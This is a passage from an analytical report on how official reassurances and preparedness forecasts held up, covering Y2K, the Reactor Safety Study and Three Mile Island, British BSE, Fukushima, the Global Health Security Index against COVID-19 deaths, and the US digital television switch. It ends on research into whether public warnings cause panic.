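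The Fed also prepared for a credit shortage among financial firms. Many traders planned to do less business around the New Year to avoid Y2K risks, and if enough of them did, sound firms might have been unable to borrow. *The Federal Reserve's contingency financing plan for the century date change* describes the standby facility the Fed created for securities dealers in response. Dealers bid at auction for options, each giving its owner the right to borrow overnight from the Fed at 1.5 percentage points above the usual market rate. They bought options covering $481 billion and used none of them, according to the New Bagehot Project's *United States: Y2K Standby Financing Facility*. Dealers may have kept trading because they had the options, so the lack of use doesn't prove that the dealer facility was unnecessary. The Fed had also proposed a special lending facility for banks in May 1999.

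### Did the messages keep people calm?

Most of the fall in public concern about Y2K came before Clinton's speech and the November booklet, so neither can explain it. The share of Americans expecting major problems fell from 34% in December 1998 to 11% in August 1999. Gallup's next poll began eight days after Clinton's speech and found 12%. The share then fell to 7% in December, so a delayed effect is possible.

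The effect of the earlier messages is harder to judge, because federal agencies finished most of their remaining repairs in the same months, and officials cited the readiness figures in their reassurances. People who grew calmer after hearing them may have been persuaded by Koskinen or by the repairs. They may also have grown tired of the subject. St. Norbert College's *Y2K Computer Problem* (1999) reported that the share of people in Wisconsin who thought there was too much coverage of Y2K rose from 35% in the spring of 1999 to 51% that autumn.

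There is better evidence that officials influenced what people did. Over the year, the share of Americans planning to stockpile food and water rose by 16 points, while the share planning to withdraw a lot of cash fell by 10. This fits the advice to store a little food and trust the banks. If people had only been reacting to good news, both shares should have fallen. But most of the rise in stockpiling came by March 1999, long before the checklist, and preparedness groups were also telling people to store food.

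The psychologist Donald MacGregor, who studied the public's response as it happened, notes in *Public response to Y2K* (2003) that newspapers carried predictions of everything from a day or two of trouble at the bank to failures of power, telephones and food distribution. The National Science Foundation (1999) funded a series of surveys for the project, reasoning that people form their views of a risk over time as information changes. Interviewers for the Oregon Survey Research Laboratory's *Y2K Perceptions Survey, December 1999* (1999) asked people whether their concern had changed over the past nine months, but not why. They also asked where people had heard about Y2K, and listed "government officials" separately from television and newspapers, although most people presumably heard officials through the media. That makes it hard to isolate the effect of official messages.

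The questionnaire covered the dangers of the precautions, which the council's advice mostly left out. Interviewers asked whether being ready for a power cut was worth the risk from generators and oil lamps, and whether keeping extra cash was worth the risk of robbery.

The best case that officials reduced public fear is in banking, where they took action as well as offering reassurance. Besides printing the extra cash, regulators inspected every bank and rated over 99% of them satisfactory, according to a Fed governor quoted by Michigan Public. The share of Americans who thought banking systems would fail fell by 29 points over the year, more than for any other system Gallup asked about. But that share had also started highest, and fear of a nuclear or defence failure halved over the same period, which the extra cash doesn't explain.

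## What happened when official reassurance about a technology proved wrong?

American officials correctly told households that Y2K would pass quietly, but similar official assurances about American reactors in 1975, British beef in 1990 and Japanese reactors before 2011 proved at least partly wrong. In each of these three cases, experts had defensible reasons for thinking the danger was small. Officials then repeated that conclusion without the experts' doubts, and many of the people in charge of precautions believed it too.

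### Estimating an accident that had never happened

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, called such an accident extremely unlikely but admitted that nobody would ever know exactly how unlikely, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

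In 1972 the AEC set out to calculate the probability anyway, and chose Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct the work. It wanted the answer partly to advise Congress on a law about compensation for nuclear accidents. Some AEC officials also hoped to prove that reactors were safe, according to a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in 1975. The NRC published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400.

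Rasmussen's team couldn't estimate the risk by counting accidents. Commercial reactors of the type they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year is one reactor-year) without melting any fuel. That record ruled out only very high accident rates. Even if a core melted once in every 67 reactor-years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 200. The team therefore broke the accident into smaller events:

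1. An event tree starts with an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens next as each safety system works or fails.
2. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works backwards to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it.
3. Analysts use failure rates for those parts and people to calculate the probability of each path through the event tree. The paths that end in a melted core add up to the core-melt probability.
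4. They combine the possible releases of radioactivity with weather and population data to estimate deaths and damage.

The first three steps produce a failure forecast, and the fourth produces an impact forecast. In an invented example, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if both emergency pumps then fail. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million reactor-years. But if 5% of pump failures have a shared cause, such as a technician making the same mistake on both pumps, both fail about six times in 10,000, which makes a melted core about six times as likely even though each pump is as reliable as before.

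WASH-1400's central estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, uncertain by a factor of five either way. For the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance of a core melt each year. The most likely core melt would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The worst accident in the study would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, almost the same number as in the 1957 estimate, but WASH-1400 put its probability at about one in a billion per reactor-year.

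The public mostly heard the executive summary's claim that non-nuclear events, such as fires and air crashes, were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to cause large numbers of deaths. The comparison covered only deaths soon after an accident, because the team had no figures on delayed deaths from the other events. This left out most of the harm from radiation. The same summary estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would cause 170 cancer deaths a year, mostly over a few decades. That is about 5,000 deaths if the rate lasted 30 years, compared with fewer than ten early deaths in an accident of the same probability.

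### The regulator changes its mind

In a 1975 press release, the NRC called the study "soundly based and impressive". In 1977, after Representative Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study's executive summary, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. His group included both critics and defenders of the study.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the use of event trees and fault trees. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its range of uncertainty was too narrow. The team that made the estimate had dealt poorly with common-cause failures and might have missed some kinds of accident, which could make the estimate too low. The team had also given operators little credit for improvising, as operators did during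 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and this could make it too high.

In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed with him about the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* was more favourable, arguing that WASH-1400's figure was probably 12 times too high and at worst less than four times too low. But it also supported Lewis on the uncertainty, finding the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

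Lewis and colleagues also thought the NRC was neglecting some of WASH-1400's most useful results. The study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human errors contributed substantially to the risk, but the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this. Officials had publicised the study's reassuring estimate of overall risk but made less use of these findings.

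On 18 January 1979, the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent Congress a new policy statement (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the study's method, and told staff to send the Lewis review to everyone known to have received the study. Just under ten weeks later, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the kind of accident the NRC had neglected.

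### What Three Mile Island did and did not refute

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened as intended but failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Operators believed the valve had closed, and they cut the flow of emergency cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. Engineers who examined the reactor in the 1980s found that about half the core had melted.

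The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island counted more than 400 reactor-years of nuclear power in the United States by the time of the accident. The table multiplies that figure by several possible core-melt rates to give the expected number of core melts at each rate.

| Core-melt rate per reactor-year | Expected melts in 400 reactor-years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
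| 1 in 100,000 (WASH-1400's low end) | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400's central estimate) | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 in 4,000 (WASH-1400's high end) | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 400 | 1 | 63% |

The accident was strong evidence against the central estimate, because a melt was about 30 times as likely if the true rate was 1 in 400. It did not prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 2% chance do happen. Someone who had been 98% sure of the central estimate, and who thought 1 in 400 was the only alternative, should have been only about 61% sure after the accident.

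Stopping the count just after an accident also makes the rate look higher than it is. American water-cooled reactors have since run for over 4,000 more reactor-years without another melted core, which puts the overall rate close to the high end of Rasmussen's range. This longer record is still an imperfect test of the 1975 estimate, because the industry changed its equipment and training after the accident.

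The President's Commission went further and concluded that, on WASH-1400's own figures, an accident like this one should have been expected within 400 reactor-years. That is hard to reconcile with a 2% chance, so the commission presumably meant a leak of this kind rather than a melted core. Such a leak had already happened in September 1977, when a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators also interfered with the emergency cooling. Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

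WASH-1400 was too pessimistic about what would happen after a core melted. It predicted that the containment building would eventually fail, but at Three Mile Island the building held. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling circuit. Pigford, a member of the commission, argued in *Supplemental View* that the safety barriers had performed better than earlier studies predicted.

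The study's forecast of no deaths and little damage outside the plant was therefore about right for the neighbours, but it left out the cost to the owner and its customers. The commission estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion, mostly for replacement electricity, if the plant could be repaired. The NRC never allowed the damaged reactor to run again.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept using Rasmussen's method and improved it. In a later study of five plants, it described ways reactors could fail that analysts had understood less well in 1975, including more common-cause failures. It also warned readers to be cautious about any estimated core-damage rate below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

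### The messages in Pennsylvania

On the first morning, William Scranton, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, told reporters that everything was under control, relying on information from the plant's owner. That afternoon he said the situation was more complex than the company had first led the state to believe, but he still saw no danger to public health.

Two days later, on Friday 30 March, NRC staff misunderstood a high radiation reading taken above the plant and recommended an evacuation. Governor Richard Thornburgh did not order one, but he advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors, and then advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. According to Meyer, a reporter for the public broadcaster WITF, Thornburgh said he was doing so "in the interest of taking every precaution".

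Geographers later estimated that the advice to leave applied to about 3,400 people. Time's *Atomic-age pioneers start their lives again* reported that about 100,000 of the area's 650,000 residents had left, or roughly 30 for every person advised to leave. A later survey for the NRC estimated that 144,000 people within 15 miles had left, or about 42 for every person advised to leave.

Some of that gap probably arose because preschool children left with relatives. If each person covered by the advice took two or three relatives, that would be 10,000 to 14,000 people. Most of the others had not been advised to leave, but they may still have had good reason to. Parents who heard that radiation might harm a four-year-old could reasonably wonder about a seven-year-old, or about a house six miles from the plant. They had also heard the company's account change within a day. Officials were privately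 considering plans to evacuate almost a third of a million people.

Scranton's reassurance about health was right. The President's Commission concluded that the radiation would have a negligible effect on physical health and that the main harm was mental stress. But officials had been wrong about the state of the reactor, and residents could not check the claim about radiation separately.

### British beef

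British vets identified BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. It had spread through manufactured feed that contained the remains of other cattle. In February 1989 a scientific working party led by Sir Richard Southwood judged it most unlikely that the disease would affect human health, mainly because people had eaten sheep with scrapie, a similar disease, for some two centuries without apparent harm. The working party added that if this judgement was wrong, the implications would be extremely serious.

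In May 1990 a pet cat was found to have died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE could pass to other species. Sir Donald Acheson, the government's Chief Medical Officer, announced that everyone could eat beef safely. John Gummer, the agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

The public inquiry led by Lord Phillips, which reported in October 2000, found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials thought the risk to people was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. They had some reason to fear one, because schools were taking beef off their menus and other countries were restricting British exports. Officials who expected any expression of doubt to produce frightening headlines had an obvious motive to leave it out.

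The absence of human cases in 1990 was weak support for the reassurance that beef was safe. If the disease took ten years to produce symptoms, people infected in the mid-1980s would still have looked healthy in 1990.

Reassurance also weakened the precautions. In November 1989 the government banned the cattle parts most likely to carry infection, such as brain and spinal cord, from human food in England and Wales. The Phillips inquiry found that officials had not told the people enforcing such measures about the possible risk to humans, and that widespread belief that beef was safe had made enforcement less rigorous. In 1995 inspectors found slaughterhouses leaving pieces of spinal cord on carcasses.

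On 20 March 1996 Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, told the House of Commons that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. He said the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. The new disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain, far fewer than some scientists had feared in the late 1990s. If Dorrell was right about the timing, more candour in 1990 would have come too late for many of them.

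The Phillips inquiry concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake". It found that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and lost confidence in what the government said about risk. The sharp fall in beef sales after Dorrell's statement is poor evidence of lost trust, since someone who fully believed him also had good reason to stop eating beef. The inquiry's judgement about betrayal is plausible, but nobody can say how much trust the government lost because of its earlier reassurance and how much it would have lost anyway once people began to die.

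### Fukushima

Under Japan's 1990 safety guidelines, reactor designers did not need to consider a long loss of electrical power, because engineers could expect to repair the power lines or the emergency generators. This was implicitly a forecast that any loss of power would be short. A commission set up by Japan's parliament and chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa reported in July 2012 that regulators had asked the power companies to write the justification for this exemption.

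On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators, disabling several backups at once. Three reactor cores melted, and engineers took more than a week to reconnect the plant to the grid.

The Kurokawa commission found that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cause a total loss of power. It also found that power companies resisted stricter rules because they feared having to shut existing reactors and weakening their position in lawsuits. A company that had told a court its reactors were safe could not easily announce that they needed major improvements.

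The Japanese government first published forecasts from SPEEDI, its computer system for predicting where radioactivity would spread, on 23 March 2011, 12 days after the Fukushima accident began. The accident had cut off the data on how much radioactivity was escaping, so staff ran SPEEDI with an assumed release rate. The results could show which way the plume might drift, but not how large a dose people would receive. By the time they were published, the government had ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of the plant to leave, and some residents of Namie and other towns had moved north-west, into the area where the most radioactive material fell.

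Japanese investigators disagreed about how much the delay in publishing SPEEDI's forecasts mattered. The Kurokawa commission thought that, without release data, SPEEDI was not accurate enough to set the first evacuation zones. It also criticised the government for leaving the public with the impression that earlier publication would have prevented their exposure. A separate government-appointed committee thought that even a map of likely directions would have helped towns choose better times and routes. That seems right for a mayor choosing between two roads, but the wind changed several times and most of the fallout to the north-west came down on 15 March, so a map from three days earlier could have misled people.

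The Kurokawa commission also criticised the government's repeated statement that the radiation would have no immediate effect on health. Residents couldn't tell whether "immediate" meant they were safe or would fall ill later. Later reviews by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation found no health effects among residents that they could attribute to radiation exposure. Officials have reason to worry about overreaction, however, because the evacuation itself caused deaths. The Kurokawa commission counted at least 60 by the end of March among patients moved from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant.

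### Reassurances that were right

In all three failures, officials started with an uncertain judgement that the risk was low. They left the uncertainty out of their public statements because they thought it would cause needless alarm, or because it would be expensive to admit. The reassurance also gave regulators, operators and inspectors less reason to look for weak points. When the danger became obvious, people had grounds to doubt everything else officials told them, including what was true.

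These cases can't show how often reassurance fails. Governments reassure people routinely but usually set up an inquiry only when something goes wrong, so inquiries mostly cover failures. A fairer test is whether the reassurances that proved correct rested on better evidence than those that failed.

| Reassurance | Main evidence at the time | Could it have revealed the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors, 1975 | A calculation, and 200 reactor-years without a melt | Only if the risk was very high |
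| British beef, 1990 | No human cases; people had eaten sheep with scrapie | Barely, given the slow onset |
| Power at Japanese reactors, 1990 | An expectation of quick repairs | Not for a large tsunami |
| US national systems and Y2K, 1999 | Tests with dates in 2000 | Largely |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | Billions of years of natural collisions at higher energies | Yes |
| MMR vaccine, about 2002 | Studies of hundreds of thousands of children | Yes |
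| Mobile phones, 2000 | Few long-term users; no clear sign of harm | Only partly |

Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years. Their reassurance relied on a natural record far longer than the experiment, whereas Rasmussen's team had to estimate a rate of one core meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years from a record of 200 reactor-years.

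In 2000 a British expert group under Sir William Stewart found that mobile phones posed no general risk to health, but it admitted gaps in the evidence and advised discouraging children from making non-essential calls. Later studies have mostly found no link between phones and brain cancer. A reassurance based on weak evidence can still be true, but officials can't yet know whether it is. Because Stewart's group had acknowledged the gaps, it could have changed its advice without contradicting itself.

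British officials had strong evidence that the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella did not cause autism, but the share of two-year-olds in England who had received it fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Alarming press coverage of a now-discredited paper probably caused much of the decline. But some parents also remembered officials telling them that beef was safe, and health officials used much the same words to reassure them about MMR.

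## Do preparedness scores predict how well a country or household copes?

Officials sometimes cite readiness scores to reassure the public, but some kinds of score predict much better than others. Before the United States switched to digital television in 2009, the ratings firm Nielsen regularly counted the homes that lacked the right equipment, and its last count was close to the number that lost service. The 2019 Global Health Security Index rated almost every country's ability to handle an epidemic, but it poorly predicted which countries would lose the fewest people to COVID-19. Later studies found that higher-rated countries did somewhat better after adjusting for age and unreported deaths, though that result depends on which estimate of deaths the researchers used.

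COVID-19 is the largest test that any preparedness score has faced, because it reached nearly every rated country within months.

### How the index rated countries

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the index in October 2019, just before the pandemic. It covers 195 countries and asks 140 questions about each, as *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* explains. The answers come from public information and feed into six categories:

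- **Prevention**, such as biosecurity and immunisation
- **Detection**, such as laboratories and disease surveillance
- **Response**, such as emergency plans and exercises
- **Health system**, such as hospital capacity and supplies
- **International norms**, such as cross-border agreements
- **Risk environment**, such as government effectiveness and public confidence in government

Each item has a weight, and the result is a score from 0 to 100. Emergency planning, for example, makes up 15.7% of the response category, and exercising the plans makes up 13.7%. A country can therefore earn points for a plan that its leaders later ignore.

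The World Health Organization's official counterpart to the index is the Joint External Evaluation, which is voluntary. About 100 countries had undergone one by 2021, and their scores closely matched those on the index.

The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) compared countries' deaths in 2020 and 2021, adjusted for age. Of the 57 high-income countries in their study, 40 did better than the United States. They blamed the US result on conflicting state policies, early rules that held up testing, and mixed messages to the public. Iceland, Australia and New Zealand were among the four countries with the lowest death ratios. All three are islands, which can control arrivals more easily than most countries.

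### More deaths in better-prepared countries

The first wider tests of the 195-country ranking also went badly, so the problem wasn't limited to the country at the top. Researchers mostly used the correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. A useful preparedness score should have a clearly negative correlation with deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, published in September 2020, found correlations with deaths per million of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation. Countries with higher scores had, if anything, more deaths. A month later, *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion about the mostly rich members of the OECD. By 2022, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests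 of the index had found that it failed.

These early tests were biased against the index in two ways. Good laboratories and death records raise a country's score, but they also help it detect more of its COVID-19 deaths. Ledesma and colleagues note that countries with weak testing and surveillance commonly under-reported deaths by a factor of 50 to 100. High-scoring countries also tend to be rich and have older populations, and age was the most important risk factor for dying of COVID-19.

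Differences in how completely countries report infections could alone hide a real benefit of preparedness. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found no relation between the index and reported cases after allowing for income. Using estimated infections instead, it found that a 10% higher score was associated with about 13% fewer infections in the first 100 days after a country's first reported case, and 9% fewer in the first 300.

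The answer also depended on when researchers looked. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the major EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

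### Correcting for age and missing deaths

Ledesma and colleagues tried to remove both distortions for 183 countries:

1. They took each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times. This includes COVID-19 deaths that nobody diagnosed.
2. They applied the American COVID-19 death rate for each age group to the country's population, to get the number of deaths it would have had at American rates.
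3. They divided the first number by the second. A ratio above 1 means that the country did worse than the United States for its age structure.

Suppose two countries each have 10 million people and 30,000 excess deaths, and the reference death rate is 0.1% for people under 65 and 2% for everyone else. If 20% of the first country's people are 65 or over, its expected deaths are 48,000 and its ratio of actual to expected deaths is 0.63. If only 5% of the second country's people are that old, its expected deaths are 19,500 and its ratio is 1.54. The two countries have the same crude death rate, but after accounting for age, the second did about two and a half times as badly.

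Before the age adjustment, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so the index accounted for about 15% of the variation between countries. With income held constant, the ratio was 0.21 lower for each extra five points on the index. Twenty extra points would correspond to a ratio about 0.84 lower, a large difference given the world average of 1.79.

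There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. The excess-death estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute in Seattle, which models deaths where records are poor. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or The Economist, which rely more on reported deaths, the relation disappeared. Those estimates may miss deaths in badly prepared countries. But IHME's model may also build in more deaths for countries with the kinds of weakness that lower their index scores, and settling the question would require better death records. NTI, which co-produces the index, posted the study on its own website, so confirmation from people with less at stake would be useful.

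In an independent study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) also used IHME's estimates, for 177 countries up to September 2021. They analysed the infection rate separately from the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for more factors, including altitude, body weight and smoking. Neither the index nor the official evaluation was meaningfully associated with either outcome.

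Wealth may explain part of the apparent benefit of high preparedness scores. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (2026) covers 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 but made little difference after that. When the researchers analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relation was no longer statistically significant in most years. The evidence supports at best a modest protective relation in the first two years.

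### Plans, governments and trust

Some parts of the index were much more strongly linked to fewer deaths than the overall score was. The table gives each part's correlation with the age-adjusted death ratio in Ledesma and colleagues' study. A more negative number means a stronger link with fewer deaths.

| Part of the index | Correlation with deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
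| Adequate infrastructure | −0.52 |
| **Whole index** | **−0.39** |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| National emergency plan | −0.23 |
| Laboratory strength and quality | −0.14 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The rating for government effectiveness predicted deaths better than the index that contained it, and its link with fewer deaths was just as strong after adjusting for income. After the same adjustment, the link between having a national plan and fewer deaths shrank by almost half and could have been due to chance. The risk environment category, which includes government effectiveness, was the only category that still predicted fewer deaths with the other two sets of death estimates.

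Bollyky and colleagues also found that countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, the world would have had about 40% fewer infections if people in every country had trusted one another at least as much as people in Denmark did, and 13% fewer if they had trusted their government at least as much. Among richer countries, where people could get vaccines, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their people.

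The 40% figure is probably too high. Countries where people distrust one another also tend to have more corruption and inequality, and the researchers tested each factor separately, so the estimate for trust may include the effects of the others. Some of the trust surveys also date from as late as 2021, after people had seen how their government handled the pandemic. Trust still plausibly helps, because even an excellent plan for keeping people at home fails if few of them comply.

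### Counting televisions

The American switch to digital television was a far simpler test. Full-power stations were due to turn off their analogue signals on 17 February 2009. After that, homes that relied on an aerial and an analogue set would need a converter box, a digital set or a cable or satellite subscription.

Nielsen already measured what people watched using equipment in a national sample of homes. Its field staff checked the television sets in more than 35,000 of those homes, according to Next TV's *3.6 Million Homes Still 'Completely Unready' For DTV Transition*. Nielsen called a home "completely unready" if none of its sets could receive digital television. Most of the figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Transition to Digital Television*. The first and last come from Erichson (2009), in *The Digital Television Switch*, and the other post-switch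 figures come from Nielsen's *800,000 homes have upgraded to DTV since June 12 transition* (2009).

| Date | Completely unready | Homes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 10.5% | about 12 million (calculated) |
| October 2008 | 7.7% | about 9 million (calculated) |
| January 2009 | 5.7% | 6.5 million |
| 15 February 2009 | 4.4% | about 5 million (calculated) |
| 7 June 2009 | 2.5% | 2.8 million |
| 14 June 2009, two days after the switch | 2.2% | about 2.5 million (calculated) |
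| 28 June 2009 | 1.5% | 1.7 million |
| July 2009 | 1.3% | about 1.5 million (calculated) |

In February, at President Obama's urging, Congress postponed the switch to 12 June. Opponents argued that the delay would confuse people who had heard the February date for months, and that stations would have to pay to keep two signals running. On the day of the switch, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency in charge of helping households, credited the delay and extra money with more than halving the number of unready homes, from 6.5 million to 2.8 million. This overstated their effect, because the 6.5 million was a January figure and the number had already fallen to about 5 million by the original deadline.

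Progress also slowed after the delay, perhaps partly because the remaining homes were harder to reach. The unready share fell by 3.3 points between October and mid-February, but by only 1.9 points in the nearly four months after that. It then fell by another point in the three weeks after 7 June, about three times as fast as in the month before. Many households evidently waited until their screens went blank and then fixed the problem, much as Quiggin had recommended for ordinary computers before 2000.

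Nielsen's last count before the switch was therefore a good forecast of how many homes would be cut off, but not of how much television they would lose. At the end of June, 60% of the unready homes could still watch something, such as a low-power local station or a foreign one across the border. Roughly 700,000 homes had no television at all. A separate survey for the broadcasters' trade association had estimated 2.2 million unready homes in early June, reasonably close to Nielsen's 2.8 million.

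The count missed problems in homes that had the right equipment. A weak signal that would only make an analogue picture fuzzy can make a digital one disappear. Some stations' digital signals covered a smaller area, and others changed frequency on the day, so viewers had to rescan for channels or buy a different aerial. The Federal Communications Commission's helpline received more than 900,000 calls between 8 and 15 June. On 14 June, about half the callers had trouble receiving one or more stations, and another 28% needed help setting up a converter box. Nobody seems to have counted how many "ready" homes lost channels.

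Officials were less successful at predicting who would be unready. They worried about older viewers, who relied on aerials more than younger ones did, but on 7 June only 1.3% of homes in Nielsen's over-55 group were unready, compared with 4.6% in its under-35 group. The worry may have helped prevent the problem, since NTIA had paid for groups to help older people connect their boxes. Officials were right to worry about minority households, since 5.1% of African American homes and 4.3% of Hispanic homes were unready, compared with 1.9% of white ones.

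### Why the coupons ran out

The government had much more trouble forecasting how many people would ask for help. NTIA offered each household up to two $40 coupons towards converter boxes, but nobody had a list of the homes that needed them. NTIA's *Outside the Box* (2010) cites estimates of 11 million and 21 million unprepared households. Congress allowed up to $1.34 billion for the coupons themselves, enough for 33.5 million of them.

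In August 2008, before the US switch to digital television, the federal telecommunications agency NTIA said it was "on track" because nearly three-quarters of the likely converter-box buyers among aerial-only homes had requested coupons. That figure left out cable and satellite subscribers who had a second set that used an aerial. Congress's auditors, GAO (2008), warned that the switch could affect up to 35% of all households, about 40 million, and that NTIA's plans for a late rush of coupon requests "remain unclear".

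Households rushed to request coupons in November and December, asking for 12.2 million. NTIA reached its spending limit in early January and started a waiting list, which grew to more than 4 million coupons. The shortage was one of the main arguments for postponing the switch.

By mid-January, NTIA had paid out only $757 million of the $1.34 billion, according to TVTechnology's *NTIA statistics reveal status of DTV converter coupon program*. Most of the rest was reserved for 11 million coupons that people had received but not used, at $40 each for up to 90 days. By the end of the programme, households had requested 64.1 million coupons and used 34.9 million, according to KSL's *Digital TV converter box program complete*. The original budget was nearly enough for the coupons people used, but far too small for the number they requested. The extra months and money probably raised both totals.

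NTIA had also warned in December 2008 that demand for converter boxes could exceed supply by 2.5 million. The following June, the electronics industry's trade association said it knew of no systemic shortage. NTIA had urged retailers to keep enough in stock, so its warning may have helped prevent one.

### Finished fixes and general capacity

Nielsen could forecast well because it counted homes without digital equipment, which would lose the main stations when those stations turned off their analogue signals, whatever the owners believed or intended. Nielsen's staff also checked the equipment themselves, whereas American agencies had largely reported their own Y2K readiness. The coupon forecasts were harder because they depended on what millions of people would later decide to do.

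The Global Health Security Index had to predict a much longer series of events. A good laboratory saves lives only if officials believe its results, leaders act on them quickly, and the public cooperates. The index gave points for many of the things a government would need, but it could not measure whether the government would use them.

Governments still have reason to rate capacity, because they can count fixes only when they know what will fail and what would prevent it. They knew this for analogue televisions but not for a new virus. A fix for a different danger may help little. The index's immunisation rating, which covers vaccines for other diseases, had a correlation of only −0.14 with COVID-19 deaths. Governments mostly have to judge capacity in national registers of AI risk too, because they usually don't know what will fail or what would prevent it.

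Bollyky and colleagues point out that the World Health Organization designed its capacity evaluation to help each country plan improvements, not to rank countries. A health minister who learns that the country has too few epidemiologists can hire more, even if the overall score predicts deaths poorly. But the minister may instead mistake a high overall score for proof that the country is ready.

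## Does warning the public cause panic, fatigue or preparation?

Public warnings very rarely cause panic. They usually make people somewhat more likely to prepare, especially if officials also say what to do. Repeated false alarms probably make some people slower to act, but researchers disagree about how much. Most of the evidence comes from fires, storms and health campaigns, so it applies only partly to AI.

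### How often do people panic?

Officials who worry about panic usually imagine crowds trampling one another. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) distinguishes two meanings of the word: extreme and groundless fear, and flight in which people drop even their strongest obligations, as when parents abandon young children. E. L. Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, which has studied how people behave in floods, earthquakes and tornadoes since the 1960s. According to *Panic* (Clarke, 2002), he said that in nearly 700 field studies he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of panic.

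The sociologist Lee Clarke describes a 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky that killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the main room, and most of them queued calmly at two side exits. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and flames came in, but few fought others to get out. Clarke thinks more people would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

Two radio broadcasts come closer to an official warning. In 1938 an American station broadcast a play about a Martian invasion as news bulletins, and newspapers reported that listeners had fled. Quarantelli points out that only 12% of the audience gave the story any credence, and that the accounts of flight came mostly from sensational press reports. Decades later a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious report of a nuclear accident, and other media soon reported widespread panic. Researchers who surveyed the audience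 found that fewer than 10% had believed the broadcast, fewer than 1% had done anything about it, and nobody had fled. These cases are good evidence against press reports of panic, but weaker evidence about how people respond to warnings they believe, because so few listeners believed the broadcasts.

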